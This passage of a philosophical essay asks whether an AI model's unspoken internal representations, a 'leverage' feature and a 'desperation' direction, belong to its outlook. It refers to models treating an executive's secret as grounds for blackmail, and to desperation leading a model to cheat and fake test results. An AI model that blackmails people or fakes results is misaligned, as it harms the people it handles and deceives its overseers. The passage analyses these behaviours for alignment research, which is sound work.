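One argument for counting an unspoken reaction as part of a model's outlook is that the model's statements are also products of training. Developers train models to disavow blackmail, so a model's disavowal is weaker evidence of its outlook than an uncoached person's would be. People can also reject an attitude and still have it, as Scanlon's spiteful teacher does. If a model kept treating an executive's secret as a reason to make threats, its refusals wouldn't show that it was free of the temptation.

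However, a model has to represent blackmail to recognise and refuse it, just as it has to represent France to avoid naming it. An assistant that read those emails without any thought of leverage would be worse at spotting a blackmailer. People often have intrusive thoughts about acts they have no desire to carry out. A model has read far more about crime than any person, so its activations probably contain many more thoughts it has no tendency to act on.

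The objections seem stronger for "leverage", because nobody has yet shown that it does anything beyond helping the model understand the emails. The argument for counting it would be much stronger if deleting "leverage" made the altered model blackmail less often but left it able to describe what the emails revealed.

Unlike "leverage", desperation has been shown to affect what the model does, and the model may not mention it. But desperation isn't a view about anything. A tired judge may give a harsher sentence without believing that the defendant deserves it more. The tiredness partly explains the sentence, but it isn't one of the judge's opinions about justice. In the same way, a "desperate" direction can help explain why a model cheated without being something the model thinks. We would learn more about the model's values if desperation led it to cheat in some situations but never in others,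 for instance if it faked test results but never harmed a user.
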